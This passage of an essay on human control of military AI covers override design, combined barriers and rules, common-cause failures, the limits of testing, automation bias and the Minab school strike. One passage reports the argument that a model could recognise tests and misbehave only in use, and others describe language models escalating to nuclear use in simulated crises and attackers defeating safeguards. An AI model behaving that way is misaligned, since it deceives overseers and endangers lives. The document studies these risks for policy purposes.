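2. The governor compares the shot with a list of prohibitions taken from the law of war and the rules for the mission. If the shot would violate any of them, the governor blocks it.
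3. It then checks whether the robot's orders actually call for firing at this target. If they don't, it blocks the shot too.
4. If the shot passes, the governor looks for a weapon and a firing position that keep the expected harm to civilians within limits, and blocks the shot if there is none.

A commander can overrule the governor, either to stop a shot it allows or to order one it has blocked. Stopping a shot requires no reason. Before ordering a blocked shot, the commander sees which prohibitions it would violate, and must then confirm the order and accept responsibility for it. The system keeps a record for later review.

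Arkin tested the idea in a simulation of a real case. In 2006 an American drone filmed about 190 suspected Taliban fighters lined up at a funeral in Afghanistan, and officers decided not to strike because the rules protected cemeteries. The simulated governor also blocked the strike. With the override, a commander who thought the target valuable enough could have ordered the strike anyway.

Making stopping easier than firing is sensible, because a commander who holds fire can often fire later but can never recall a shot. The design also includes most parts of a good emergency clause, such as naming who may invoke it, recording its use and reviewing the decision. But it lacks a list of shots that no commander may order, so the governor would protect civilians more from the robot's errors than from the commander's. The record would deter a commander only if somebody read it and could punish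 the commander for what it showed.

### Emergency access in hospitals

Hospitals provide the best figures on everyday use of overrides. Their record systems usually limit staff to the records of patients they are treating, but a doctor may have to treat an unconscious patient whose record they don't have permission to open. Many systems therefore let staff open any record by stating a reason, a feature known as "break the glass".

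*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), by Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg, examined a month of logs from hospitals in central Norway. Staff used the exception to open the records of 54% of the patients whose files were viewed, and 43% of the system's users used it. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was far too common to count as exceptional. Many of the stated reasons came from a preset list or explained nothing. The logs contained about 295,000 uses of the exception, and checking them at one minute each would take about 4,900 hours, the work of about 30 full-time employees for that month.

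Staff probably used the exception mostly to do their jobs rather than to snoop, because the normal permissions did not account for patients moving between wards or doctors consulting colleagues. The figures are therefore evidence of badly designed permissions as much as of a weak override.

When staff override controls routinely, a fatal mistake can also go unnoticed. In 2017 a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee overrode a medicine cabinet's controls while looking for a sedative and took out a drug that paralyses the muscles instead, and the patient died. The nurse later told the state nursing board that staff were then using overrides every day, even to get a bag of fluid.

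The hospital comparison fits some weapons systems but not others. Like hospital staff, an officer who checks AI-proposed targets in a busy war makes many decisions a day, with little time and rules that don't fit every case. If the software blocks a tenth of the targets and the officer thinks most of those blocks are wrong, overriding will soon become a habit. But nobody overrides a nuclear launch lock in ordinary work, so no habit can form, except perhaps in exercises.

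Hospitals also had a good reason to make their override easy, since a patient may die if a doctor is locked out, while unjustified access usually harms only privacy. With weapons, wrongly blocking an override and wrongly allowing one can both kill, so a designer would want to make overrides harder than they were in the Norwegian system. The most useful lesson is to track how often the override is used. If a commander learns that officers overrode the software in 40% of cases, either the rule or the officers need attention, and the commander can find out which while the log is still short enough to read.

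### Whether exceptions swallow the rule

The Norwegian figures support the view that exceptions end up replacing the prohibition, as does the spread of the argument from speed. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Still, the argument from speed, which justified an exception for incoming missiles, now appears in a chapter on the future of targeting in general.

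The opposite view is that a prohibition without exceptions will not survive its first serious test. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines is good evidence for this. It has no emergency clause, and a state at war cannot leave until the war ends. In 2025 the threat from Russia led Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland to give notice that they would withdraw. Ukraine, which could not lawfully withdraw, declared the treaty suspended. More than 160 states remained, but few of them expected an invasion. The ban on blinding lasers has no emergency clause either and has held, though hardly any army has badly wanted such lasers.

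Officials can also reinterpret an absolute rule in secret. The UN Convention against Torture allows no exceptions, even in war. In an August 2002 memo, the US Justice Department kept to the letter of that rule by defining torture so narrowly that interrogators could do almost anything that didn't cause pain comparable to that of organ failure or death. The department withdrew the memo in 2004, after it had leaked. An open waiver that was signed, dated and set to expire would have been easier for Congress to find and stop, but it would also have made torture officially permissible, which is a serious drawback.

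This dispute matters less for AI than it might, because a prohibition on AI would leave a country defenceless less often than the dispute suggests. A rule that the planning assistant may not release a weapon binds only the assistant. In almost any emergency an officer can still release it, so the rule delays the response only by the time a person needs to decide. That delay becomes dangerous when people are too slow, which mostly happens when missiles, shells or drones are already on their way. A government can write an exception for these attacks into the rule in peacetime, limit it to targets that are objects, and test the system for it. Nobody then has to declare an emergency during the attack, and officials have no vague clause to interpret too broadly.

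Some needs will still be unforeseen, and for those a waiver is better than secretly reinterpreting the rules. The defects in the Pentagon's waiver for autonomous weapons are easy to fix. For example, the deputy secretary could limit each waiver to six months and have someone other than the four reviewers review it when it expires.

Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest candidate for a prohibition with no exception. A senior defence official told the Washington Post, in a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the department was not considering any policy to hand that decision to AI. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would forbid using AI to authorise a launch. A country can prepare for the president being dead or out of reach, the usual argument for an exception, by giving the authority and the code to another person. Eisenhower, the British and the Soviets all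 faced that possibility, and each left the last decision to people.

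## Combining barriers and rules: comparing their failures with numbers

A government that wants people to keep the final decision about a weapon can combine a barrier with a rule, as nuclear forces do. The Department of Defense prevents deliberate misuse of nuclear weapons with design features, such as locks, and operating procedures, such as the two-person rule. Under that rule, whenever anyone has access to a weapon, at least two screened people who know the task must be present, and each must be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised action. OpenAI also combines technical and contractual safeguards for military work, and calls this a "multi-layered approach".

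The main argument for combining barriers and rules is that they tend to fail for different reasons. If a tired officer forgets a rule, a missing cable can still keep an AI disconnected from a weapon. A technician may be able to install that cable, but a rule can forbid it and require inspections. Barriers and rules can also strengthen each other. Forcing a lock to break a rule leaves evidence for a court martial, and a lock is more useful if a rule limits who may hold the key.

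The main argument against adding safeguards is that each one can also block a needed use. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a history of nuclear weapon safety by Sandia engineer Jason Weaver, describes how the Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s because it might make them less reliable. Whether another safeguard is worthwhile depends on how often it prevents a wrongful use and how often it blocks a needed one.

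### Three arrangements compared

Suppose commanders want to keep an AI planning assistant from releasing weapons, except in a few emergencies when people would be too slow. Let W be the harm done by one wrongful use and B the harm done when a safeguard blocks one needed use. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured them. The aim is to find out which ones matter.

With a rule alone, the assistant could wrongly release a weapon on 1,000 occasions a year and does so on one of them, on average. Emergencies that require the weapon happen once in 50 years, and the rule blocks the needed use in only 1% of them because officers can nearly always set it aside in time. That is an average of 0.0002 blocked uses a year. The expected yearly loss is therefore W + 0.0002B, where W is the loss from one wrongful use and B is the loss from one blocked use.

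A barrier alone is breached on one occasion in 100,000, which causes 0.01 wrongful uses a year. But it also blocks the needed use in half of all emergencies, so the yearly loss is 0.01W + 0.01B.

An override reduces the share of emergencies blocked to 5%. It also adds 0.05 wrongful openings a year (one every 20 years) by people who are mistaken, deceived or malicious. The loss becomes 0.06W + 0.001B.

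| | Expected yearly loss | If B = W | If B = 100W | If B = 10,000W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | W + 0.0002B | 1.0002W | 1.02W | 3W |
| Barrier alone | 0.01W + 0.01B | 0.02W | 1.01W | 100.01W |
| Barrier with override | 0.06W + 0.001B | 0.061W | 0.16W | 10.06W |

The best choice changes where two options have equal losses. The plain barrier and the barrier with an override lose the same amount when 0.01W + 0.01B = 0.06W + 0.001B. This simplifies to 0.009B = 0.05W, so B is about 5.6W. The barrier with an override and the rule lose the same amount when 0.06W + 0.001B = W + 0.0002B. This simplifies to 0.0008B = 0.94W, so B is 1,175W.

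The plain barrier is therefore best if a blocked use does less than about 5.6 times as much harm as a wrongful one. The override is best from there up to about 1,175 times, and the rule alone is best beyond that. If engineers could not build an override, the rule would beat the plain barrier once a blocked use did more than about 101 times as much harm as a wrongful one.

A plain barrier is clearly the better choice for nuclear launch. A wrongful launch could start a nuclear war, so W is enormous. B is small because the president can still order a launch through people if the assistant is blocked. For a laser that defends a base against drones, B could be thousands of times W if a wrongful shot destroys a farmer's drone and a blocked shot lets a bomb hit a barracks. The ratio of B to W is much lower if the wrongful shot might hit a crewed helicopter, which is a good reason to keep crewed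 aircraft outside any exception.

### The inputs that matter

Changing one input at a time shows how far the result depends on each guess.

| Change to the illustrative figures | Plain barrier best below | Rule alone best above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6W | 1,175W |
| Breaches of the rule fall to one in 10,000 | 5.6W | 50W |
| Breaches of the barrier rise to one in 10,000 | 5.6W | about 1,060W |
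| Wrongful openings rise to one every two years | 56W | about 610W |
| Override blocks 25% of emergencies | 10W | 196W |
| Emergencies happen once in five years | 0.56W | about 118W |

The barrier's failure rate hardly affects the choice. Raising it tenfold leaves the 5.6W threshold unchanged, because both arrangements use the same barrier, and lowers the other threshold by only a tenth. In this model, the choice depends much more on how people use the override, how often they break the rule, and how often emergencies occur, although engineers tend to concentrate on the barrier's strength.

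If wrongful openings exceed about 0.91 a year, either the plain barrier or the rule is always better than the override. Hospital staff in Norway opened records through their emergency override thousands of times a day, so a military override that became equally routine could easily exceed that limit. The override is also never the best option if people breach the rule on fewer than about one in 15,500 occasions.

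Frequent emergencies favour looser arrangements. For a base that faces ten mass drone attacks a year, both thresholds fall by a factor of 500, and the rule alone becomes best once B exceeds about 2.4W. This supports writing an exception for incoming drones in peacetime, but not one for an emergency that may never happen.

The model is crude in at least two ways. It treats every wrongful use as equally harmful, although someone who defeats a barrier is more likely than someone who forgets a rule to be a determined attacker, and may do more damage. It also uses averages, so it counts a 1% yearly chance of harm W as a yearly loss of 0.01W. If W is the harm from a nuclear war, a government may reasonably refuse that chance whatever the benefit.

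Such figures are also easy to misread. According to Weaver, American agencies in the 1960s quoted probabilities of a nuclear accident without making clear whether they meant one weapon or all of them, and whether they covered a year or a lifetime. Some agencies assumed a crash had already happened, while others included the chance of one. This caused confusion about whether a design met the standard. A claim that a barrier around an AI system "fails once in 100,000" is similarly useless without the words "per occasion" or "per year".

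### Safeguards that fail together

Adding a rule to a barrier helps less when the same cause can make both fail. If a wrongful use required both to fail and their failures were unrelated, the rates given above would multiply, and the assistant would wrongly release a weapon about once in 100,000 years. If one in ten of the barrier's failures came from something that also broke the rule, it would do so about once in 1,000 years, which is still very good but a hundred times as often.

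Simpler numbers show why. Take two safeguards that each fail once in 100 times:

1. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01, or once in 10,000.
2. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats both. Shared failures then have a probability of 0.001.
3. The remaining failures have a probability of 0.009 for each safeguard, and they coincide with probability 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081.
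4. The total is 0.001081, or about once in 925.

Almost all of that total comes from the shared cause. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the failure rate only from once in 925 to about once in 1,000. Halving the share of failures that have a common cause, from a tenth to a twentieth, would reduce it to about once in 1,700. Separating two safeguards may therefore be a better use of money than adding a third.

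Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in 10 billion if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail for the same reason, in which case nine of them add no protection.

Nuclear power stations have the best figures on how often failures share a cause, because their operators have recorded equipment failures for decades. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that when a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the same cause stops both pumps about 1% of the time. The share is about 2% for human causes, such as poor maintenance, and 3.5% for environmental ones, such as heat or debris.

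These shares are much lower than the tenth assumed above. But even a 1% share would make the two example safeguards fail together about once in 5,050 times, twice as often as if they failed independently. Pumps are a favourable case, because engineers have had decades to find and remove their shared causes of failure. Recorded common-cause failures fell from about 33 a year around 2000 to about 3 a year by 2017–2020. Comparable research on digital control systems was still unfinished in July 2026, and nobody has published such figures for military AI.

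Software has a worse record. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write 27 versions of one program, then ran each version on a million inputs. The average version failed on only seven inputs in 10,000, but different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, presumably because the programmers found the same parts of the problem hard. Two AI filters from different companies may likewise give less protection than they seem to, because both may miss the same unusual request.

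Dung and Mai found a similar problem in methods for training AI models to behave well. The methods practical enough for ordinary use, including training on human or AI feedback, shared almost all of the weaknesses they considered. They call their analysis exploratory, and it relies on argument, not measurement. Still, a model's trained refusals and a filter that reads the same text are not independent, because an officer who labels live drone images as a training exercise may get past both.

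For the planning assistant, the likeliest shared causes are probably organisational:

- One administrator manages the assistant's permissions, the gateway to the weapons network and the logs that would reveal a change to either.
- One order from a senior commander waives the rule and tells technicians to connect the cable.
- One contract amendment removes several of a supplier's safeguards, such as OpenAI's limit to cloud deployment and the role of its cleared staff.
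- One false report of an attack persuades the duty officer to set the rule aside and the keyholder to open the barrier.

Some of these shared causes of failure are easy to reduce. The military can give the gateway and the logs to different administrators, who report to different commanders. It can put the keyholder outside the chain of command of the officer who wants the weapon, and give the keyholder a separate source of information about the attack. A single order that overrides every barrier is harder to guard against, because armed forces exist partly to make sure everyone follows the same order. A statute helps because a commander cannot lawfully waive it, and a barrier that takes hours to remove also helps.

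### Requiring two people out of three

If one person holds the only key to an override, that person may be absent in an emergency or may agree to a wrongful request. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each possible keyholder is absent 10% of the time and would agree to a wrongful request 1% of the time. With a single keyholder, the override is unavailable in 10% of emergencies, double the 5% allowed in the model. Requiring more people reduces misuse but makes it more likely that someone is missing.

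| Who must approve | Unavailable | Open to misuse |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 10% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | about 3% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | about 0.03% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.0001% |

Two-of-three approval is unavailable only when at least two holders are absent. If each holder has a 10% chance of being absent, the chance that exactly two are absent is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7%, and the chance that all three are is 0.1%, for a total of 2.8%. If each has a 1% chance of being corrupt, the same calculation gives about a 0.03% chance that at least two are. Both risks are lower than with a single holder, and such a double improvement is rare in the design of safeguards.

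In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members are experts on this subject, chose the stricter version for an online election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to read the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that all three parts were required so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee permanently lost his part, and the association had to annul the election. Heise's *WTF* comments that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. According to the journalist Graham Turner, they required only two of the three parts for the rerun.

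Unlike an election, which can be held again, an air defence that stays locked during an attack may have no second chance to work. The two-of-three arrangement could change the earlier comparison considerably. Suppose there are five wrongful requests a year to open the barrier. A single holder who agrees to 1% of them produces the 0.05 wrongful openings a year assumed in the model. Two-of-three approval would cut that to about 0.0015. The override would then be better than the plain barrier whenever B exceeded about 0.17W, instead of 5.6W.

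That improvement depends on the holders deciding independently. If all three would obey the same improper order or believe the same false report one time in 200, wrongful openings rise to about 0.026 a year and the threshold returns to about 2.9W. All three could also become unavailable at once, for example if a missile hits the headquarters where they work. Choosing three people in different places, with different superiors, would be better, even if it makes approval a little slower.

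### What testing can show

The model's assumed breach rate for the barrier is one in 100,000 occasions. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that the barrier passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. When all n tests pass, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, this is about 3/n, so 300 tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below about 1%.

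Tests are therefore good at ruling out fairly high failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, calculates that 299 prompts with no misbehavior are enough to rule out a 1% failure rate. AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, is large enough for such a test.

Showing a lower failure rate takes proportionally more trials. Showing that the rule fails less than once in 1,000 occasions takes about 3,000 occasions without a failure, or three years of use at 1,000 a year. Showing that the barrier fails less than once in 100,000 takes about 300,000, or 300 years. Engineers can send 300,000 test messages through a gateway in an afternoon, but they can't fly a drone with a keyed switch that many times. If the military replaced the assistant's model every month, each version would be used on only about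 83 real occasions. Even without a failure, that would be enough to show only that the failure rate is below roughly 4%.

Confirming the failure rates of the safest machines by testing would take impractically long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, on average, to see a single failure, or 10,000 copies for 114 years. The safety of nuclear weapons is similarly hard to confirm from accident records. Thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would show only that the chance of an explosion per accident is below about 10%, whereas the American standard is one in a million.

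Weaver explains that weapon designers responded by using two or three safety subsystems, each with a failure rate of about one in 1,000, and multiplying the rates to reach one in a million or one in a billion. Testing a subsystem to one in 1,000 is feasible. But the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently, which Weaver says becomes harder to achieve as a design grows more complex.

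Independence is very hard to test. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. If engineers then assumed independence, they would estimate that a system of three such programs, in which two must agree, fails about three times in 100 million hours. The true rate would be more than 300 times higher. Designers of weapon parts can support an assumption of independence with physics, for example by studying how a switch melts, but no comparable theory predicts when two officers or two AI models will make the same mistake.

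### Why adversaries break the assumptions

The 3/n formula assumes that future occasions will resemble the tests, but an adversary looks for ones that don't. Suppose exactly one of the billions of billions of messages a gateway could receive makes it release a weapon by mistake. Random testing would almost certainly miss that message, and the gateway might never fail in ordinary use, but an attacker who found the message could make it fail every time.

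Newer statistical methods have the same problem. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes how to test until the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is acceptably low, but its basic form assumes that inputs arrive independently from one fixed source. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which covers AI agents that may try a task several times, warns that its guarantees depend on assumptions that audits do not test. An enemy who changes tactics after each failure deliberately violates such assumptions.

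The AI system itself might also behave differently in use than in tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) starts from an argument for safety based on test results. If a badly trained model would misbehave on 1% of tasks, then about 1,000 clean tests reduce the chance that the model is bad from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct only if the model behaves the same way in tests and in use. A model that could recognise tests and misbehave only in use would pass all 1,000, so the chance that the model is bad would still be 50%.

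Repeated attempts also make a safeguard more likely to fail. If a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests, someone who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who has broken one safeguard can use what it reveals, such as an administrator's password, to break the next. Keyholders are vulnerable too, since an attacker can study all three and approach the two most in debt.

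Finally, an adversary can manufacture emergencies. The model uses a fixed rate of one emergency in 50 years, but an enemy can send cheap decoy drones or feed false readings to a radar as often as it likes, hoping that someone will open the override. If this worked even once a year, the override would be worse than the rule alone on both wrongful uses and blocked ones. A base cannot limit these attempts by shutting down, as a coded lock can after too many wrong guesses, because it has to keep responding to alarms.

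## What an AI system can still influence without access

An AI system without access to weapons can still influence the people who control them, just as a false radar reading can. An AI planning assistant can choose an officer's targets, rank a commander's options or report an attack that isn't happening. If the officer approves whatever appears on the screen, a ban on access does little more than stop the AI from entering the final command itself. Any further protection depends on how well people check the AI's output.

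### From a photograph to an approved strike

Suppose the assistant proposes targets for a large air campaign, and a barracks on its list has since become a school. Several people have a chance to notice. The times below are illustrative, because actual times vary a lot between campaigns.

| Stage | What a person could notice | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A satellite photographs the building | An analyst could see a playground | Hours or days |
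| A database lists the building as a barracks | An analyst could see that the entry is older than the playground | Months or years |
| The assistant reads thousands of entries and picks 300 | Almost nothing, because nobody watches this step | Seconds |
| The assistant ranks the building 12th and writes four lines about it | A planner could ask how old the evidence is | A minute or two |
| Specialists review the risk to civilians | They could check recent images and find the school's website | Minutes to hours, if anyone does this job |
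| An officer approves the strike | The officer could refuse or ask for more evidence | Seconds to minutes |

The analysts at the early stages have the most time to find the mistake, but they don't know that anyone is about to bomb the building. The officer at the end can stop the strike but sees only four lines of text about it. The officer can question a doubtful statement, but the lines may all be accurate and still leave out a newer photograph, which the officer can't discover without another source.

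Omissions also influence larger decisions. A commander who receives three plans will probably choose one of them. A president who is told of incoming missiles may have less than ten minutes to respond, and any second assessment may rely on the same sensors.

### How readily people defer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The researchers varied how competent they said the adviser was.

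People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and no lives depended on their answers. The experiment also compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it doesn't prove that training would change anyone's behaviour. But a short course that makes officers comfortable with a tool without teaching them how it fails could plausibly do harm.

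Colin Holbrook and colleagues found strong deference to AI advice in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of people, classified them as enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's randomly generated opinion before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58% of the time in one experiment and 67% in another, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. They had committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so asking officers to do the same may not be enough to prevent deference.

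Experts are less susceptible to wrong AI suggestions, but they can still be misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group classified about 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45% when it was wrong. The least experienced group's accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

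People also miss events that an automated aid fails to report. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit. Students whose aid failed to announce certain events responded correctly to only 59% of them, although their gauges worked perfectly. Students without an aid responded correctly to 97% of the same events.

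A similar error contributed to the deaths of two British airmen in March 2003, when an American Patriot missile battery shot down their Tornado jet. The battery's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide and that their training had taught them to trust the system.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes that realistic conditions "systematically transform nominal supervision into rubber-stamping". The experiments support a weaker claim, that people often defer and that experience reduces the problem without removing it. None of the experiments tested trained targeting officers during a war.

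### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested what AI might recommend in a nuclear crisis. Three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced its intentions and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

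At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model ever surrendered or made a concession, although the models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly passive in open-ended games but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

The study shows that these models could produce detailed arguments for using nuclear weapons, and that small changes to the scenario altered their behaviour. It is much weaker evidence of how a model would advise a real president. Payne asked the models to play leaders in a contest, not to help a worried human find a way out of a crisis. There were few games, no humans played under the same rules, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested.

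*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how AI models and 214 national security experts played a game about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and the two groups differed significantly in their individual choices. The study did not test how a person decides after reading a model's advice.

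The lack of concessions in Payne's games may matter more than the nuclear strikes, because a president would probably notice a recommendation to use nuclear weapons but might not notice that a list of options omitted a compromise. Researchers could test for such omissions by asking models to list options in a crisis and counting how often the lists include a concession.

### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

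For now, the Pentagon is less interested in nuclear uses of AI than in planning, intelligence analysis and office work, according to Scharre and Depp (2026). It used AI for planning and analysis in Iran.

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said AI helped staff process vast amounts of information while humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer stated in a sworn declaration in June that xAI's Grok had contributed to workflows in the Maven Smart System for strikes on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Maven is an intelligence and targeting platform built by Palantir. "Contributed to workflows" could mean anything from summarising messages to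 proposing targets.

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military investigators said US forces were probably responsible, according to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, but other officials said it had been nearly complete for months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

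Most of what the public knows about AI's role in the Minab school strike comes from anonymous officials who described the unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. They blamed flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports their account that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* adds that Maven helped cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that no one from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site.

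According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* (2026), an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. If this is right, the correction didn't reach the people who needed it because the two systems weren't linked. It is still sensible to disconnect a planning assistant from a launcher, but its advice can get worse if it also loses access to newer evidence.

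The same reporting found no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it. Just Security also cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. If those reports are correct, part of the failure was that people ignored warnings, which is different from trusting a machine too much.

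A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The finding concerns the attack's legality and doesn't establish what AI contributed. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. The Pentagon had published no findings on either question by October.

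Cooper's statement that humans decide could be true and still leave open how well they decided. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing of Congress's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission on 16 September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that AI had shortened decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. The five witnesses came from advocacy groups, research institutes and a university, and none came from the Pentagon, according to the witness list in the commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). The hearing was therefore useful for its arguments but could not establish what happened at Minab.

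### Banning AI from launch or from targeting

Lawmakers disagree about how far a nuclear prohibition should reach. The Senate committee's ban covers only the launch decision, so a model could still choose which cities and bases a war plan targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would also forbid AI from choosing those targets.

Two sections of her bill conflict. One bans AI from nuclear target selection and launch outright. The other lists the same uses among "high-consequence" applications, which senior officials may approve after testing and legal review. The ban is clearer, but a government lawyer could argue that Congress would not create an approval process for something it had forbidden. Neither section bans AI from nuclear early warning, where a false report could do more damage than a badly chosen target.

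Engineers could enforce most of a ban on AI launching weapons with a separate network and human-held keys, which would stop software from sending the launch order. AI could still influence the decision if a president asked a chatbot on a phone whether to send the order.

A ban on using AI in nuclear targeting would be harder to implement. Administrators could allow only approved programs on the computers that hold nuclear war plans, and block all connections to outside models. But planners would still need intelligence about silos, bunkers and mobile launchers, and an AI system may have found these in satellite images. A pair of coordinates looks the same whether a person or a model found it. Analysts could label each record with its origin, and the planning computer could reject any that came from AI, but this would depend on honest labelling at every earlier step.

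The bill borrows its definition of AI from a 2020 law that covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. Read literally, this definition could include ordinary software that matches warheads to targets. Congress would need to say which programs it wants to exclude, and whether finding a possible target counts as selecting it.

For conventional strikes, the bill relies on better human review. Each high-consequence application would need an identified person or chain of people in charge. They would need relevant information "to the extent technically feasible", a practical ability to stop the system, and a procedure for referring uncertain outputs to someone else. Just Security objects that none of the Senate bills it examined specifies how much time, information and independence a reviewer needs. Defense One's *New bill aims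 to regulate military uses of AI* (2026) reports that Gillibrand's bill had no co-sponsors when she announced it in June, though she planned to offer parts of it as amendments to the defence bill.

### When advice prevents mistakes

Removing AI from targeting altogether would also lead to more deaths if AI catches mistakes that people miss. Task & Purpose (2026) reports that Joseph Votel, a retired general, supports using AI in target selection because it can search huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the September hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. Software that compared old and new photographs might well have detected the walls and football pitch at Minab. Palantir has since added tools to Maven that re-check the intelligence behind a target, which have reportedly found some anomalies.

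Whether AI advice reduces harm also depends on how many strikes it makes possible. Suppose a staff working by hand prepares 100 targets a day and gets 5% of them wrong, which leads to five mistaken strikes. With AI, the same staff prepares 1,000 and gets 2% wrong. The error rate falls, but mistaken strikes rise to 20 a day. The system would still meet the standard in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, under which error rates must be no higher than those of trained human operators. These figures are invented, but Just Security cites a reported tenfold rise in the number of targets the US military could process in a day with Maven.

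Faster strikes may shorten a war and save more people than the extra mistakes kill. Someone defending them on these grounds would need evidence about the war as a whole, not just a low error rate per target.

### Making people check

The most promising remedy is to give the reviewer evidence that has not passed through the AI system or its main database. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters displayed a training scenario as a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked directly with the warning satellites and radars, found no missiles and stood down. The school at Minab had its own website and was active on social media. A second AI tool reading the same targeting database would probably have repeated the first one's mistake.

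Engineers could enforce part of this remedy in software by programming the approval screen to reject any building that doesn't have both a photograph from the past 30 days and at least one source from outside the targeting database. The program can verify the dates but not whether anyone looked at the photograph.

An enforced delay would give people time to review each target. Delay makes no sense against incoming missiles, but a building will usually still be there the next day. Giving each of 1,000 targets ten minutes of one officer's attention takes about 167 hours, or 14 officers working one 12-hour shift each. For targets such as buildings, a shortage of review time results largely from choices about staffing and tempo. A waiting period alone would achieve less, because a busy officer may spend it working on the next target.

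Officers could also record their reasons, including one fact that supports the strike and does not appear in the assistant's summary, so that they have to open another source. If the form accepted "reviewed and approved", officers would soon enter that phrase routinely, as happened with the preset reasons in the Norwegian hospitals. Investigators could later compare the reasons with what the strike hit.

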